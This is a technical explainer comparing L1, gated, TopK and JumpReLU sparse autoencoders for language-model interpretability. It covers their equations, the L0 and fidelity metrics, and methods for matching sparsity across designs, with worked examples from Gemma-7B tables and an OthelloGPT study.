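# Comparing L1, gated, TopK and JumpReLU sparse autoencoders fairly on one sparsity–fidelity frontier

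## Four kinds of sparse autoencoder and the curve that compares them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. It turns each activation vector into a combination of a few directions from a large learned collection, then rebuilds the vector from that combination. Researchers use SAEs to make the larger model easier to understand, since single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things. A popular explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the theory and the methods for undoing the overlap, including SAEs. If only a few features are present on any one word, a much wider hidden layer with a tight limit on activity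 might separate them.

The sparse autoencoder designs compared most often are L1, gated, TopK and JumpReLU. They differ in how they keep most hidden units at zero. A paper that proposes a new design usually supports it with a plot of reconstruction quality against the number of active units, with one curve per design. To interpret the plot, readers need the designs' equations, the definitions of the axes, and some idea of what else may have changed between curves.

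### The common skeleton

Take one token of text (a word or a piece of one) and read a vector $x$ with $d$ entries off some site in the model. A typical site is the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output. The SAE has $n$ hidden units, with $n$ much larger than $d$, and computes

$$\pi(x) = W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad f(x) = \sigma(\pi(x)), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

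The encoder is everything up to $f(x)$. Its matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has $n$ rows and $d$ columns, its bias $b_{\text{enc}}$ has $n$ entries, and the $n$ numbers in $\pi(x)$ are the pre-activations. The activation function $\sigma$ sets most of these to zero and lets no negative ones through, which leaves the latent activations $f(x)$. The decoder multiplies them by $W_{\text{dec}}$ ($d$ rows, $n$ columns) and adds a bias $b_{\text{dec}}$. If $v_i$ stands for the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, the output is a weighted sum:

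$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(x)\, v_i.$$

A latent is a hidden unit together with its column $v_i$, the dictionary is the set of columns, and the width is $n$. A latent is active on a token when $f_i(x) > 0$, the convention used by Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. The support is the set of active latents. For a sense of scale, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on the language model Gemma 2 9B. For their interpretability study, they picked SAEs with roughly 20, 75 and 150 latents active on an average token.

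Some papers subtract $b_{\text{dec}}$ from $x$ before encoding. This doesn't change what the encoder can express, because the encoder bias can absorb the difference.

Training minimises a loss of the form

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}},$$

averaged over a large sample of tokens. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. $S$ is a penalty on activations that are not sparse, the sparsity coefficient $\lambda$ sets its weight, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ stands for whatever extra term a design needs to train properly. The designs fill in $\sigma$, $S$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ differently.

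### L1

The oldest of the four, which papers variously call the standard, vanilla, ReLU or baseline SAE, uses $\sigma = \mathrm{ReLU}$, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f(x)\|_1,$$

where $\|f\|_1$ is the sum of the latent activations. What one would like to penalise is their number, $\|f\|_0$. But the count does not change under a small change of the weights, so it gives gradient descent nothing to follow. The sum does change, and it serves as a stand-in.

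An L1 penalty penalizes the size of an activation as well as its presence, so training settles on activations that are systematically too small (shrinkage). The penalty can also fall without the activations becoming any sparser, because halving every encoder output and doubling every decoder column halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, who set the pattern for this design, prevented this by holding each $v_i$ at length one. Conerly and colleagues, also at Anthropic, later penalized $\sum_i f_i \|v_i\|_2$ instead, which makes the constraint unnecessary because the rescaling doesn't change this sum.

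The ReLU encoder has a further problem, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate with a toy picture in the JumpReLU paper. In a version with invented numbers, a latent's pre-activation is around 3 when its feature is present and varies between −0.5 and 0.5 when the feature is absent. A ReLU passes the positive values, so the latent is active on many tokens where it should be zero. Lowering the bias by 0.5 removes these false activations but also reduces every correct activation by 0.5, because the bias affects both whether the latent is active and how strongly. The gated, TopK and JumpReLU designs all separate the two.

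### Gated

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), make the separation explicit by giving the encoder two paths:

$$f(x) = \mathbf{1}[\pi^{\text{gate}}(x) > 0] \odot \mathrm{ReLU}(\pi^{\text{mag}}(x)),$$

$$\pi^{\text{gate}}(x) = W_{\text{gate}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{gate}}, \qquad \pi^{\text{mag}}(x) = W_{\text{mag}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{mag}}.$$

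Here $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere. The gating path determines which entries are nonzero, and the magnitude path determines how large they are.

The on/off step has zero gradient almost everywhere, so a penalty on the output of the gate would train nothing. The loss works on the gate's pre-activations instead:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi^{\text{gate}}(x))\|_1 + \|x - \hat{x}_{\text{frozen}}(\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi^{\text{gate}}(x)))\|_2^2.$$

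The last term is needed because the step function blocks the main reconstruction error's gradient from reaching the gate. With the penalty alone, training would push the gate's pre-activations down. The auxiliary term trains them to reconstruct the input as well. It decodes them with $\hat{x}_{\text{frozen}}$, a copy of the decoder that receives no gradient, so that values under an L1 penalty do not shape the dictionary. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues let this term's gradient update the decoder on a one-layer language model, reconstruction at a given sparsity got worse.

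To save parameters, the design ties the two encoders' weights. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{mag}}$ is row $i$ of $W_{\text{gate}}$ times a learned positive factor $e^{r_i}$. The tied design has only $2n$ more parameters than an L1 SAE of the same width, and in the same ablation it did slightly better than two independent encoders. The decoder still runs twice at each training step, which increases the step's compute by 50%.

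### TopK

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, dropped the penalty. Their SAE, which they adapted from the $k$-sparse autoencoder that Makhzani and Frey introduced in 2013, keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations on each token and zeroes the rest:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}})), \qquad \mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2.$$

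There is no $\lambda$ to tune, because $k$ fixes the number of active latents directly. (The code also applies a ReLU, which hardly ever matters: the $k$ largest of many thousands of pre-activations are almost always positive.)

In practice, TopK training needs more than that loss to prevent dead latents, which have stopped activating altogether. In Gao and colleagues' ablations, up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. They initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and add an auxiliary loss $\|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2$, where $e = x - \hat{x}$ is what the SAE failed to reconstruct and $\hat{e}$ is a reconstruction of $e$ from the dead latents with the largest pre-activations. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, give 512 dead latents and a weight of 1/32 as the usual settings. With both measures in place, 7% of the latents were dead in Gao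 and colleagues' largest SAE, which had 16 million. So a comparison of TopK against an older L1 recipe also compares two ways of dealing with dead latents, which may account for a good part of the gap.

### JumpReLU

JumpReLU keeps the single encoder of the L1 design and gives each latent its own learned threshold $\theta_i > 0$:

$$f_i(x) = \pi_i(x)\, H(\pi_i(x) - \theta_i), \qquad \mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f(x)\|_0,$$

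where $H$ is the step function, 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. A pre-activation above the threshold passes through unchanged. One below it becomes zero. The penalty is now the count itself, which equals $\sum_i H(\pi_i(x) - \theta_i)$.

How can one train this? On any single token a tiny change in $\theta_i$ normally changes nothing at all, so the gradient with respect to the threshold is zero. The average loss over many tokens is smooth, however, because some tokens always have a pre-activation near the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues worked out its derivative:

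$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\,2\theta_i\, v_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}) \,\big|\, \pi_i(x) = \theta_i\,\big] - \lambda\Big)\, p_i(\theta_i).$$

Here $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the probability density of the latent's pre-activation at the threshold, which measures how often tokens land very close to it. Slightly raising the threshold silences the latent on those tokens. The first term in the bracket is the reconstruction error this adds, and $\lambda$ is the penalty it removes. Gradient descent lowers the threshold when the added error is larger than the penalty removed, and raises it when the error is smaller.

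Training estimates this quantity with a straight-through estimator, a substitute derivative for the backward pass through a function whose real derivative is useless. The substitutes are

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\big[z H(z-\theta)\big] := -\frac{\theta}{\varepsilon} K\!\left(\frac{z-\theta}{\varepsilon}\right), \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial\theta} H(z-\theta) := -\frac{1}{\varepsilon} K\!\left(\frac{z-\theta}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

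with $K$ a rectangular window of width one. Only tokens whose pre-activation lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of the threshold contribute. The average over a batch is then a standard kernel density estimate of the true derivative. A very small $\varepsilon$ makes the estimate noisy and a large one biases it; the paper settles on 0.001, for activations scaled to a mean square of one.

In a JumpReLU SAE, the L0 penalty sends gradients only to the thresholds, so only the reconstruction loss trains the encoder weights and the dictionary. The same is true of the encoder weights and dictionary in a TopK SAE, where the choice of k sets the sparsity.

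### How close the four are

A gated encoder with tied weights is a JumpReLU encoder. Rajamanoharan and colleagues prove this in an appendix to the gated paper, and the argument takes three lines. Leave out $b_{\text{dec}}$ and look at one latent. The gate is open when $w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x + b_{\text{gate}} > 0$. Multiply by the positive factor $e^{r}$, which turns $w_{\text{gate}}$ into $w_{\text{mag}}$, and the condition reads $w_{\text{mag}} \cdot x + e^{r} b_{\text{gate}} > 0$. Now add $b_{\text{mag}} - e^{r} b_{\text{gate}}$ to both sides:

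$$\pi^{\text{mag}}(x) > \theta, \qquad \theta = b_{\text{mag}} - e^{r} b_{\text{gate}}.$$

So the latent outputs $\pi^{\text{mag}}(x)$ when it exceeds $\theta$ and zero otherwise. (If $\theta$ is negative, the ReLU still cuts at zero and the latent behaves like an L1 one.) A trained gated SAE can therefore be rewritten in the single-encoder form without changing its output, so any difference between the gated and JumpReLU curves must come from training. Gated SAEs adjust their thresholds using an L1 penalty and an auxiliary reconstruction, while JumpReLU SAEs use an estimated gradient of the number of active latents.

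TopK can also be written as a JumpReLU, with a threshold $\theta(x)$ that depends on the token. Any threshold between the $k$-th and the $(k+1)$-th largest pre-activation gives the same output as TopK. In a JumpReLU SAE, each latent has its own threshold, which is the same for every token, so the number of active latents varies from token to token. In a TopK SAE, all latents share one threshold on a given token, and that threshold changes with the token's pre-activations to keep exactly $k$ latents active. The BatchTopK variant of Bussmann and colleagues falls between the two. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes how it becomes a JumpReLU SAE with one threshold for all latents after training.

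*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) derives the similarity between these autoencoders in another way. It fixes the dictionary, starts from all-zero activations, and takes one step of the proximal gradient method, a standard algorithm for sparse approximation. For each latent, this step chooses the $v \geq 0$ that minimizes $\tfrac{1}{2}(v-u)^2$ plus a penalty, for some number $u$. If the penalty is $\lambda v$, the best choice is $\max(u - \lambda, 0)$, a ReLU that subtracts $\lambda$ from every value it keeps. If the penalty is a constant $\lambda$ for any nonzero value, keeping a positive $u$ unchanged gives a total of $\lambda$ and dropping the latent gives $u^2/2$, so the step keeps $u$ when $u > \sqrt{2\lambda}$, which is JumpReLU. A hard cap of $k$ nonzero values gives TopK.

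Zhu and colleagues offer this as a principled explanation of why TopK and JumpReLU do better than ReLU, but the lemma seems too narrow to fully support it. The lemma concerns one step with the dictionary held fixed, and it has no bearing on which dictionary each training method learns.

| Design | A latent is active when | Sparsity penalty | Auxiliary term | Sparsity setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
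| L1 | its pre-activation exceeds 0 | $\lambda$ times the sum of activations | none | $\lambda$ |
| Gated | its gate pre-activation exceeds 0 (with tied weights, a learned threshold per latent) | $\lambda$ times the sum of positive gate pre-activations | reconstruction from the gate through a frozen decoder | $\lambda$ |
| TopK | its pre-activation is among the $k$ largest on the token | none | reconstruction of the leftover error from dead latents | $k$ |
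| JumpReLU | its pre-activation exceeds a learned threshold | $\lambda$ times the number of active latents | none | $\lambda$ |

Gao and colleagues trace autoencoders with sparsity penalties such as L1 back to 2007, but the later papers use the L1 recipe that Bricken and colleagues published in 2023 as their baseline. The other three kinds followed in 2024: gated in April, TopK in June (in the preprint *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*) and JumpReLU in July. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still compares all four, testing JumpReLU, L1 and gated SAEs against a TopK default on the same stored activations, with the same width and training budget. Much later work instead relies on a ranking from a few plots published in 2024. For example, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adopts JumpReLU for a new set of SAEs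 on the Qwen3 models because earlier work had found it slightly ahead of gated and TopK.

### The two axes

The horizontal axis is L0, the mean number of active latents per token:

$$\text{L0} = \mathbb{E}_x \|f(x)\|_0.$$

For a TopK SAE it equals $k$. For the other designs it is an outcome of training, and one learns it by measuring.

The vertical axis is fidelity, for which papers use several measures. Normalised MSE, also called the fraction of variance unexplained, divides the squared reconstruction error by the error of always predicting the mean activation $\bar{x}$:

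$$\text{normalised MSE} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\|x - \bar{x}\|_2^2}.$$

A value of zero means perfect reconstruction, and one means the reconstruction is no better than predicting the mean. The value depends on preprocessing. Gao and colleagues scale every input vector to length one, so each token starts out with the same weight. On raw activations, tokens with longer vectors count for more.

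The other measures put the reconstruction back into the language model. Write $\text{CE}(\phi)$ for the model's cross-entropy loss, its usual score for next-token prediction, when a function $\phi$ replaces the activations at the site. Delta LM loss is the rise that the SAE causes:

$$\Delta = \text{CE}(\text{SAE}) - \text{CE}(\text{identity}).$$

Loss recovered rescales the same quantity so that replacing the activations with zeros scores 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1:

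$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}(\text{SAE}) - \text{CE}(\text{identity})}{\text{CE}(\text{zero}) - \text{CE}(\text{identity})}.$$

The rescaling makes numbers from different sites very hard to compare. In the gated paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues list the losses of Gemma-7B with parts of layer 20 zeroed. The intact model has a loss of 2.54. Zeroing the residual stream raises it to 19.59, zeroing the output of the MLP (the layer's feed-forward block) only to 2.69, and zeroing the attention output only to 2.57. The same 0.1 increase in loss would therefore give an SAE a score of 99.4% on the residual stream, about 31% on the MLP output, and well below zero on the attention output.

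High scores on the residual stream are therefore easy to get. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE scores 98.2% on GPT-4, but GPT-4 with that SAE spliced in predicts text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. At a single site, the rescaling only relabels the axis and doesn't change the order of the SAEs, but switching from normalised MSE to a loss-based measure can.

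### The frontier

Each trained SAE is one point on the plot. To get a curve, a researcher fixes the design, the width and the site, trains a series of SAEs with different values of $\lambda$ or $k$, and joins the points. This curve is the design's frontier, the best reconstruction the training method reaches at each L0.

When fidelity is plotted so that higher is better and design A's curve lies above design B's, the vertical gap is how much better A reconstructs with the same number of active latents, and the horizontal gap is how many fewer active latents A needs for the same reconstruction. The gated paper's claim that gated SAEs need about half as many active latents as L1 SAEs describes the horizontal gap. It sounds more dramatic than the vertical gap on the same plot because the curves flatten as L0 grows.

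A frontier shows the results of particular training runs, which may fall short of what the design could do, so the plot alone can't show whether a dip comes from a bad run or a bad design. At some sites in Gemma-7B and Pythia-2.8B, for example, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that loss recovered did not rise steadily with L0, which they attributed to difficulties in training.

The curve also applies to only one SAE width. Gao and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, an infinitely wide SAE with $k = 1$ could reconstruct everything perfectly by keeping a latent for every possible vector, but it would explain nothing.

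Sometimes the curves cross, and which design is better then depends on L0. Bussmann and colleagues found this when they compared BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs with 16,384 latents on Gemma 2 2B, at targets of 16, 32 and 64 active latents. BatchTopK raised the language model's loss less than JumpReLU did at 16, but more at 32 and 64. Its normalised MSE was lower at all three. The choice between them therefore depends on whether one wants very sparse codes or more faithful ones, and on which measure one cares about. Three points per curve are too few to say much about where between 16 and 32 the loss curves cross.

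### What a gap may consist of

If one curve lies clearly above the other over the whole range, the better design may have learned better dictionary directions. It may instead have directions that are no better but an encoder that chooses a better support, meaning a more suitable set of active latents. Or it may choose much the same latents and estimate their magnitudes more accurately, in which case a correction that takes little compute might close the gap if applied to the other SAE after training.

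The rest of the gap may have little to do with the design. The gated paper gives its L1 baselines dictionaries 50% wider, to make up for the extra compute of a gated training step. Gao and colleagues compare TopK, gated and L1 SAEs at one width of 32,768. Both are reasonable ways to equalize the budget, but they could rank two designs differently if their performance is close. Learning rates, the treatment of dead latents and the number of settings tried also affect a curve.

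These details can matter more than the activation function. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) measures how much interventions on single latents damage a model's output, which differs from reconstruction but has the same comparison problem. In a comparison across language models, interventions on JumpReLU latents had done less damage than interventions on TopK latents. Among SAEs of equal width on layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B, they did slightly more ($p = 0.036$). The difference was far larger between two JumpReLU SAEs from different training recipes, which had median damage of 0.51 and 2.06 on a log scale.

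## Bringing dictionaries to the same sparsity

With TopK, a researcher sets L0 directly by choosing $k$. In the other three designs, the sparsity coefficient $\lambda$ sets roughly how much reconstruction error an active latent must save to be worth keeping. The L0 that a given $\lambda$ produces depends on the site, the width, the learning rate and how well training went.

The connection between $\lambda$ and L0 is loose, as the per-run results in Rajamanoharan and colleagues' gated SAE paper show. On the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma-7B, a gated SAE with $\lambda = 0.0005$ has an L0 of 28.0, and an L1 SAE with a $\lambda$ one tenth as large has an L0 of 27.8. Gated SAEs with $\lambda = 0.0002$ have an L0 of 46 at layer 6, about 63 at layer 13 and 123 at layer 20. Two L1 SAEs at layer 20 with $\lambda = 0.00003$ but different learning rates have L0s of 25.2 and 39.1. At layer 6, weakening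 the L1 penalty from 0.00003 to 0.00002 even reduced L0, from 18.1 to 10.5, probably because so many latents had died, with 17% alive in the first run and 6% in the second.

Giving two designs the same $\lambda$ therefore matches nothing. Researchers have several ways of dealing with this, each with its own error.

### Sweeps and interpolation

Researchers usually avoid having to match single SAEs by comparing whole frontiers, but this takes a lot of compute. The automated interpretability study in the JumpReLU paper by Rajamanoharan and colleagues covers 154 SAEs from three designs at nine sites, so each curve has five or six points. At 8 billion tokens per SAE, training them all takes about 1.2 trillion tokens.

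A curve also hides a decision about which runs belong on it. The gated paper lists 11 L1 runs for the layer 20 residual stream. Five of them are dominated, meaning that another L1 run is both sparser and more faithful. In those five, between 3% and 36% of the latents are alive; in the other six, at least 88% are. Dropping the dominated runs is sensible if the frontier is supposed to show the best a method can do. But the best of many runs tends to beat the best of a few, so a design with more attempts gets a slightly flattering curve. (Here the counts are 11 L1 runs and 10 gated ones, which is close enough.)

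To get a number at one particular L0, someone has to read between the points. Gao and colleagues needed this in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* for a plot of normalised MSE against width at L0 = 128. Their TopK SAEs sat exactly at 128 and the others did not, so they interpolated the others with a piecewise linear function in log-log space. If runs at $L_1$ and $L_2$ have errors $e_1$ and $e_2$, the estimate at a target $t$ between them is

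$$\log e(t) = \log e_1 + w\,(\log e_2 - \log e_1), \qquad w = \frac{\log t - \log L_1}{\log L_2 - \log L_1}.$$

A power law is a straight line on log-log axes, so linear interpolation on those axes is exact if the error follows a power law between the two runs, and a decent approximation if it nearly does.

The gated paper's tables allow a worked example. These are the runs near L0 = 20 at layer 20 of the Gemma-7B residual stream:

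| Design | L0 | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 16.0 | 94.48% |
| L1 | 21.3 | 95.73% |
| L1 | 25.2 | 90.71% |
| L1 | 27.8 | 97.15% |
| Gated | 12.3 | 97.14% |
| Gated | 15.6 | 97.70% |
| Gated | 28.0 | 98.53% |

Take a target of 20, and interpolate loss recovered itself against log L0. For L1 the neighbours are 16.0 and 21.3, so

$$w = \frac{\ln(20/16.0)}{\ln(21.3/16.0)} = \frac{0.223}{0.286} = 0.78,$$

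and the estimate is $94.48 + 0.78 \times 1.25 = 95.45\%$. For the gated design the neighbours are 15.6 and 28.0, $w$ is 0.42, and the estimate is $97.70 + 0.42 \times 0.83 = 98.05\%$. The gap is 2.6 points.

Applying Gao and colleagues' log-log version to delta LM loss gives 0.77 for L1 and 0.32 for gated. These values convert back to the same 2.6 points.

Hiding a run and predicting its score from its neighbours gives an estimate of the interpolation error. Interpolating between the L1 runs at 16.0 and 27.8 predicts 95.86% for the run at 21.3, which actually scored 95.73%. For the gated run at 15.6, the prediction is 97.54% and the actual score is 97.70%. Errors of about 0.15 points are too small to account for a gap of 2.6 points, but they would obscure the difference between two nearly tied designs.

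The gap is still specific to these SAEs, because the L1 dictionaries are 50% wider than the gated ones and were trained with higher learning rates.

### Taking the nearest run

It is tempting to skip the interpolation and use whichever run landed closest to the target. Applied to the same runs, this goes wrong quickly:

| Target L0 | L1, interpolated | Gated, interpolated | Gap, interpolated | Gap, nearest runs |
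|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95.45% | 98.05% | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 22 | 95.90% | 98.19% | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| 25 | 96.58% | 98.37% | 1.8 | 7.8 |

At a target of 20, the nearest L1 run has an L0 of 21.3 and the nearest gated run has 15.6. The gated SAE competes with a quarter fewer active latents, so its lead shrinks to 2.0 points. At a target of 22 the nearest gated run is suddenly the one at 28.0. Now the gated SAE has the extra latents, and its lead grows to 2.8 points while the interpolated gap has gone down. At 25 the nearest L1 run is one of the dominated ones, with 3% of its latents alive, and the gap jumps to 7.8 points. (The interpolation leaves that run out. If the nearest-run method leaves it out as well, the gap is 1.4.)

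The direction of the error depends on where the runs lie, so the error doesn't consistently favour either design. It is largest where runs are far apart and the curve is steep.

Bussmann and colleagues argue that the JumpReLU study directly compared SAEs of quite different sparsity because it picked the SAEs closest to a desired sparsity. This criticism applies to the part of the study in which people rated latents for interpretability, where Rajamanoharan and colleagues picked runs this way. Their reconstruction plots show whole curves, so they don't depend on this choice.

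Bussmann and colleagues chose one $\lambda$ for each $k$ so that the JumpReLU SAE would have about as many active latents as the TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. For targets of 16, 32 and 64 active latents, they used 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 on GPT-2 Small, and 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 on Gemma 2 2B. The Gemma coefficient is 5 times the GPT-2 one at 16 active latents but 1.25 times at 64, so a rule for converting one model's coefficients into another's would have to change with the target. This is still a nearest-run method, with the search done beforehand. They left JumpReLU out of their plot of different widths at exactly 32 active latents because, they said, its L0 can't be fixed.

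### Training towards a target

It can be fixed approximately. The JumpReLU paper describes a loss with the target built in:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\left(\frac{\|f(x)\|_0}{L_0^{\text{target}}} - 1\right)^2.$$

The penalty is zero when the count equals the target and grows as the count moves away from it in either direction. A token with too many active latents pushes the thresholds up, and one with too few pushes them down. The gradient reaches the thresholds through the same straight-through estimator as the ordinary L0 penalty. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried this penalty with $\lambda = 1$ on the residual stream after layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The trained SAEs were close to their targets, and their fidelity at a given L0 was similar to that of ordinary JumpReLU SAEs.

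The method has a side effect, at least if one implements the formula as written. It applies to each token separately, and the average of a square splits into two parts. With $N$ for the count on a token and $T$ for the target,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{N}{T} - 1\right)^2\right] = \left(\frac{\mathbb{E}[N]}{T} - 1\right)^2 + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(N)}{T^2}.$$

The first part pulls the mean towards the target, as intended. The second penalises variation between tokens, which moves the SAE some way towards TopK's fixed count. This second effect is sizeable. The paper scales activations to a mean squared length of one, so at $\lambda = 1$ a token that uses twice the target number of latents incurs a penalty as large as the typical loss from reconstructing a token as all zeros. The similar fidelity suggests that this did little harm at the one site tested. Penalising the batch average instead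 would avoid the issue.

An L1 SAE has no threshold to train the count with, so it can't use this loss as it stands. A controller that adjusts $\lambda$ during training works for both designs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built one in *SynthSAEBench* to bring several designs to the same L0 on synthetic data, where they know the true features. They describe the relation between $\lambda$ and L0 as nonlinear and model-dependent, which agrees with the tables above.

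Their controller multiplies $\lambda$ by a factor $m$ and keeps a running average $\bar\ell$ of the L0 measured on each batch. After every step it compares $\bar\ell$ with the target $\ell^*$ and sets

$$m \leftarrow m\,(1 \pm \Delta), \qquad \Delta = 0.0003 \cdot g \cdot \tanh\!\left(10\,\frac{|\bar\ell - \ell^*|}{\ell^*}\right),$$

with a plus sign when too many latents are active and a minus sign when too few are. The tanh limits each adjustment. The gain $g$ is normally 1 and drops to 0.01 when L0 is already moving towards the target, so that the controller doesn't overshoot. It also keeps $m$ between 0.01 and 100. Suppose the target is 25 and L0 is stuck at 30. Then $\Delta$ is about 0.00029 and $m$ doubles in roughly 2,400 steps, a little over 1% of a training run of about 195,000 steps.

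With a controller, researchers don't need a separate sweep for every sparsity target, but the penalty changes during training, so the resulting SAE may not be equivalent to one trained at the final $\lambda$ throughout. For L1 SAEs, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raise the coefficient gradually over the first third of training before the controller takes over. The learning rate falls to zero over the last third, so most of the correction has to happen in the middle third. A run that is still far from its target after that becomes less and less able to recover. Researchers using a controller should still measure L0 on held-out data and report it.

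### Eight dictionaries for OthelloGPT

In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) had to match eight kinds of SAE to the same sparsity. They tested whether illegal moves can be detected from the activations of OthelloGPT, a small transformer that learned to predict Othello moves from move sequences alone. Their detector measures how far the activation vector travels from one move to the next, compares that distance with the usual distance at the same point in legal games, and checks for a change around the move in question. On the raw activations after layer 5, it scores an illegal move higher than a legal one 68% of the time, where chance is 50%.

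Cao and colleagues then computed the same distance between SAE latent activations to see whether any dictionary separated legal from illegal moves better. They used L1, gated, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, two variants that change the penalty during training (p-Anneal, with and without gating), and two that compare activations with learned prototypes (SpaDE and a cosine version of it). They did not include JumpReLU. All eight SAEs had 8,192 latents on 512-dimensional activations.

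At each family's default settings, L0 ranged from 32.5 to 1,808. The densest SAE had 56 times as many active latents as the sparsest and used 22% of its dictionary on an average move. The distance between two latent vectors depends on how many entries can differ, so any ranking of these eight SAEs would have reflected the number of active latents as well as the design.

Cao and colleagues first chose the best configuration from each family, using an equal-weight average of loss recovered, variance explained, and two measures of how well the latents capture the state of the board. The mean L0 of these eight configurations, 219.16, became the shared target. They then replaced each one with the configuration in its family's grid closest to the target in log L0, regardless of its score. The resulting L0 values range from 183.79 to 260.13, so the ratio of densest to sparsest fell from 56 to 1.42.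 In that comparison, the gated SAE came first with about 75%, and several other dictionaries also beat the raw activations.

Cao and colleagues report only the ranking at matched sparsity. Comparing it with a ranking at default settings would show how much the matching mattered.

This is the nearest-run method again, with a denser grid. On the Gemma-7B curves above, the remaining L0 ratio of 1.42 corresponds to about half a point of loss recovered for gated SAEs and 1.7 points for L1 SAEs, which would matter between close competitors. The target also depends on which SAEs are included. The prototype SAE with cosine similarity could not exceed an L0 of about 183 at any setting, which kept the target from going higher, and an arithmetic mean gives the densest nominees the most weight.

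The eight SAEs still differed in other ways at equal L0. Their scores for reconstructing the board from labelled latents ranged from 0.464 to 0.938. Five were existing releases trained on raw activations, while Cao and colleagues trained the other three on standardised activations. They disclose this and describe the result as a comparison of architectures at matched L0, with the latents on different input scales.

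### Vertical and horizontal gaps

The same advantage can sound very different depending on whether it is measured as the vertical or the horizontal gap between two curves. Near L0 = 28 on the Gemma-7B residual stream, the L1 SAE recovers 97.15% of the loss and the gated SAE recovers 98.53%, a vertical gap of 1.4 percentage points. But a gated SAE with an L0 of 12.3 recovers 97.14%, so measured horizontally, the gated SAE reaches about the same fidelity as the L1 SAE with 56% fewer active latents.

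Both statements are correct, and the slope of the curve links them. If fidelity rises by $s$ points for each unit of $\ln \text{L0}$, a vertical gap of $\delta$ points corresponds to a ratio of about $e^{\delta/s}$ in L0, which grows without limit as $s$ approaches zero. In the gated tables, reducing L0 from 15.6 to 8.2 lowers fidelity by 1.55 points, while a similar proportional reduction from 123.4 to 67.3 lowers it by only 0.28 points. So at the dense end of the curve, a design that was 0.28 points better could reach the same fidelity with 45% fewer active latents.

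The horizontal reading also fails when one curve never gets as high as the other. No listed L1 run at this site recovers more than 97.95%, whereas the gated runs reach 99.3% at an L0 of 67.3. We can't tell from these runs how many active latents an L1 SAE would need for 99%.

The vertical gap can look too small when it is measured in loss recovered. At L0 = 28, the L1 SAE raises the language model's loss by 0.49 and the gated SAE raises it by 0.25, about half as much, but the difference in loss recovered is only 1.4 points. A careful report gives the vertical gap in delta LM loss, along with the horizontal gap and the fidelity at which it was measured.

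### How tiny activations inflate L0

All of these methods use the raw L0 count, which treats an activation of 0.001 the same as an activation of 3. This matters most for L1 SAEs, which can't cut off weak false activations without also weakening the correct ones.

Even rare stray activations can inflate L0. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an SAE has 131,072 latents and that each is active by mistake on one token in 5,000. An average token then has 26 stray latents. If real activations have a size of about 1 and the strays have a size of 0.01, in nearly perpendicular directions, the strays together change the squared error by about 0.003. If the SAE also has 26 real activations per token, the strays double its L0 from 26 to 52 with almost no change in fidelity. Compared at equal fidelity, it would seem to need twice as many active latents per token as an SAE that removes the strays. Wider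 dictionaries have more latents that can be active by mistake, so the extra width that the gated paper gives its L1 baselines may raise their L0 slightly as well as improving their reconstructions.

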